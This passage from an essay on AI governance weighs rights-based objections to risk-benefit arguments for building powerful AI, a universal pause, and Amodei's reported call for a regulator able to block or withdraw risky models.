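A believer in rights would object to the calculation because it treats a life lost to disease as equivalent to a life that a developer put at risk. Many people think harming someone differs from failing to help, and a patient's claim to a cure doesn't normally entitle a doctor to endanger the neighbours. The point about authoritarian powers counts against one country stopping alone, but not against a pause that includes everybody, and thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support that. If Amodei would refuse, he would have to rest his case on the lost benefits and on his belief that developers can build AI safely.

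A veto would give the right some force, but if every individual held one, a single refusal among eight billion people would stop everything. A public agency is more workable. According to The Decoder, Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, much as the American aviation regulator can ground aircraft.

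Under such a veto, Halt is the fallback but isn't inevitable. Officials who shared the camps' values and the pessimists' view of safety checks would refuse Proceed but approve Conditional if they put the risk of Proceed at 5%. If they put it at 25%, as the pessimists do, they would refuse both. The agency would answer only to its own country's voters, but a system it approved could kill people anywhere.
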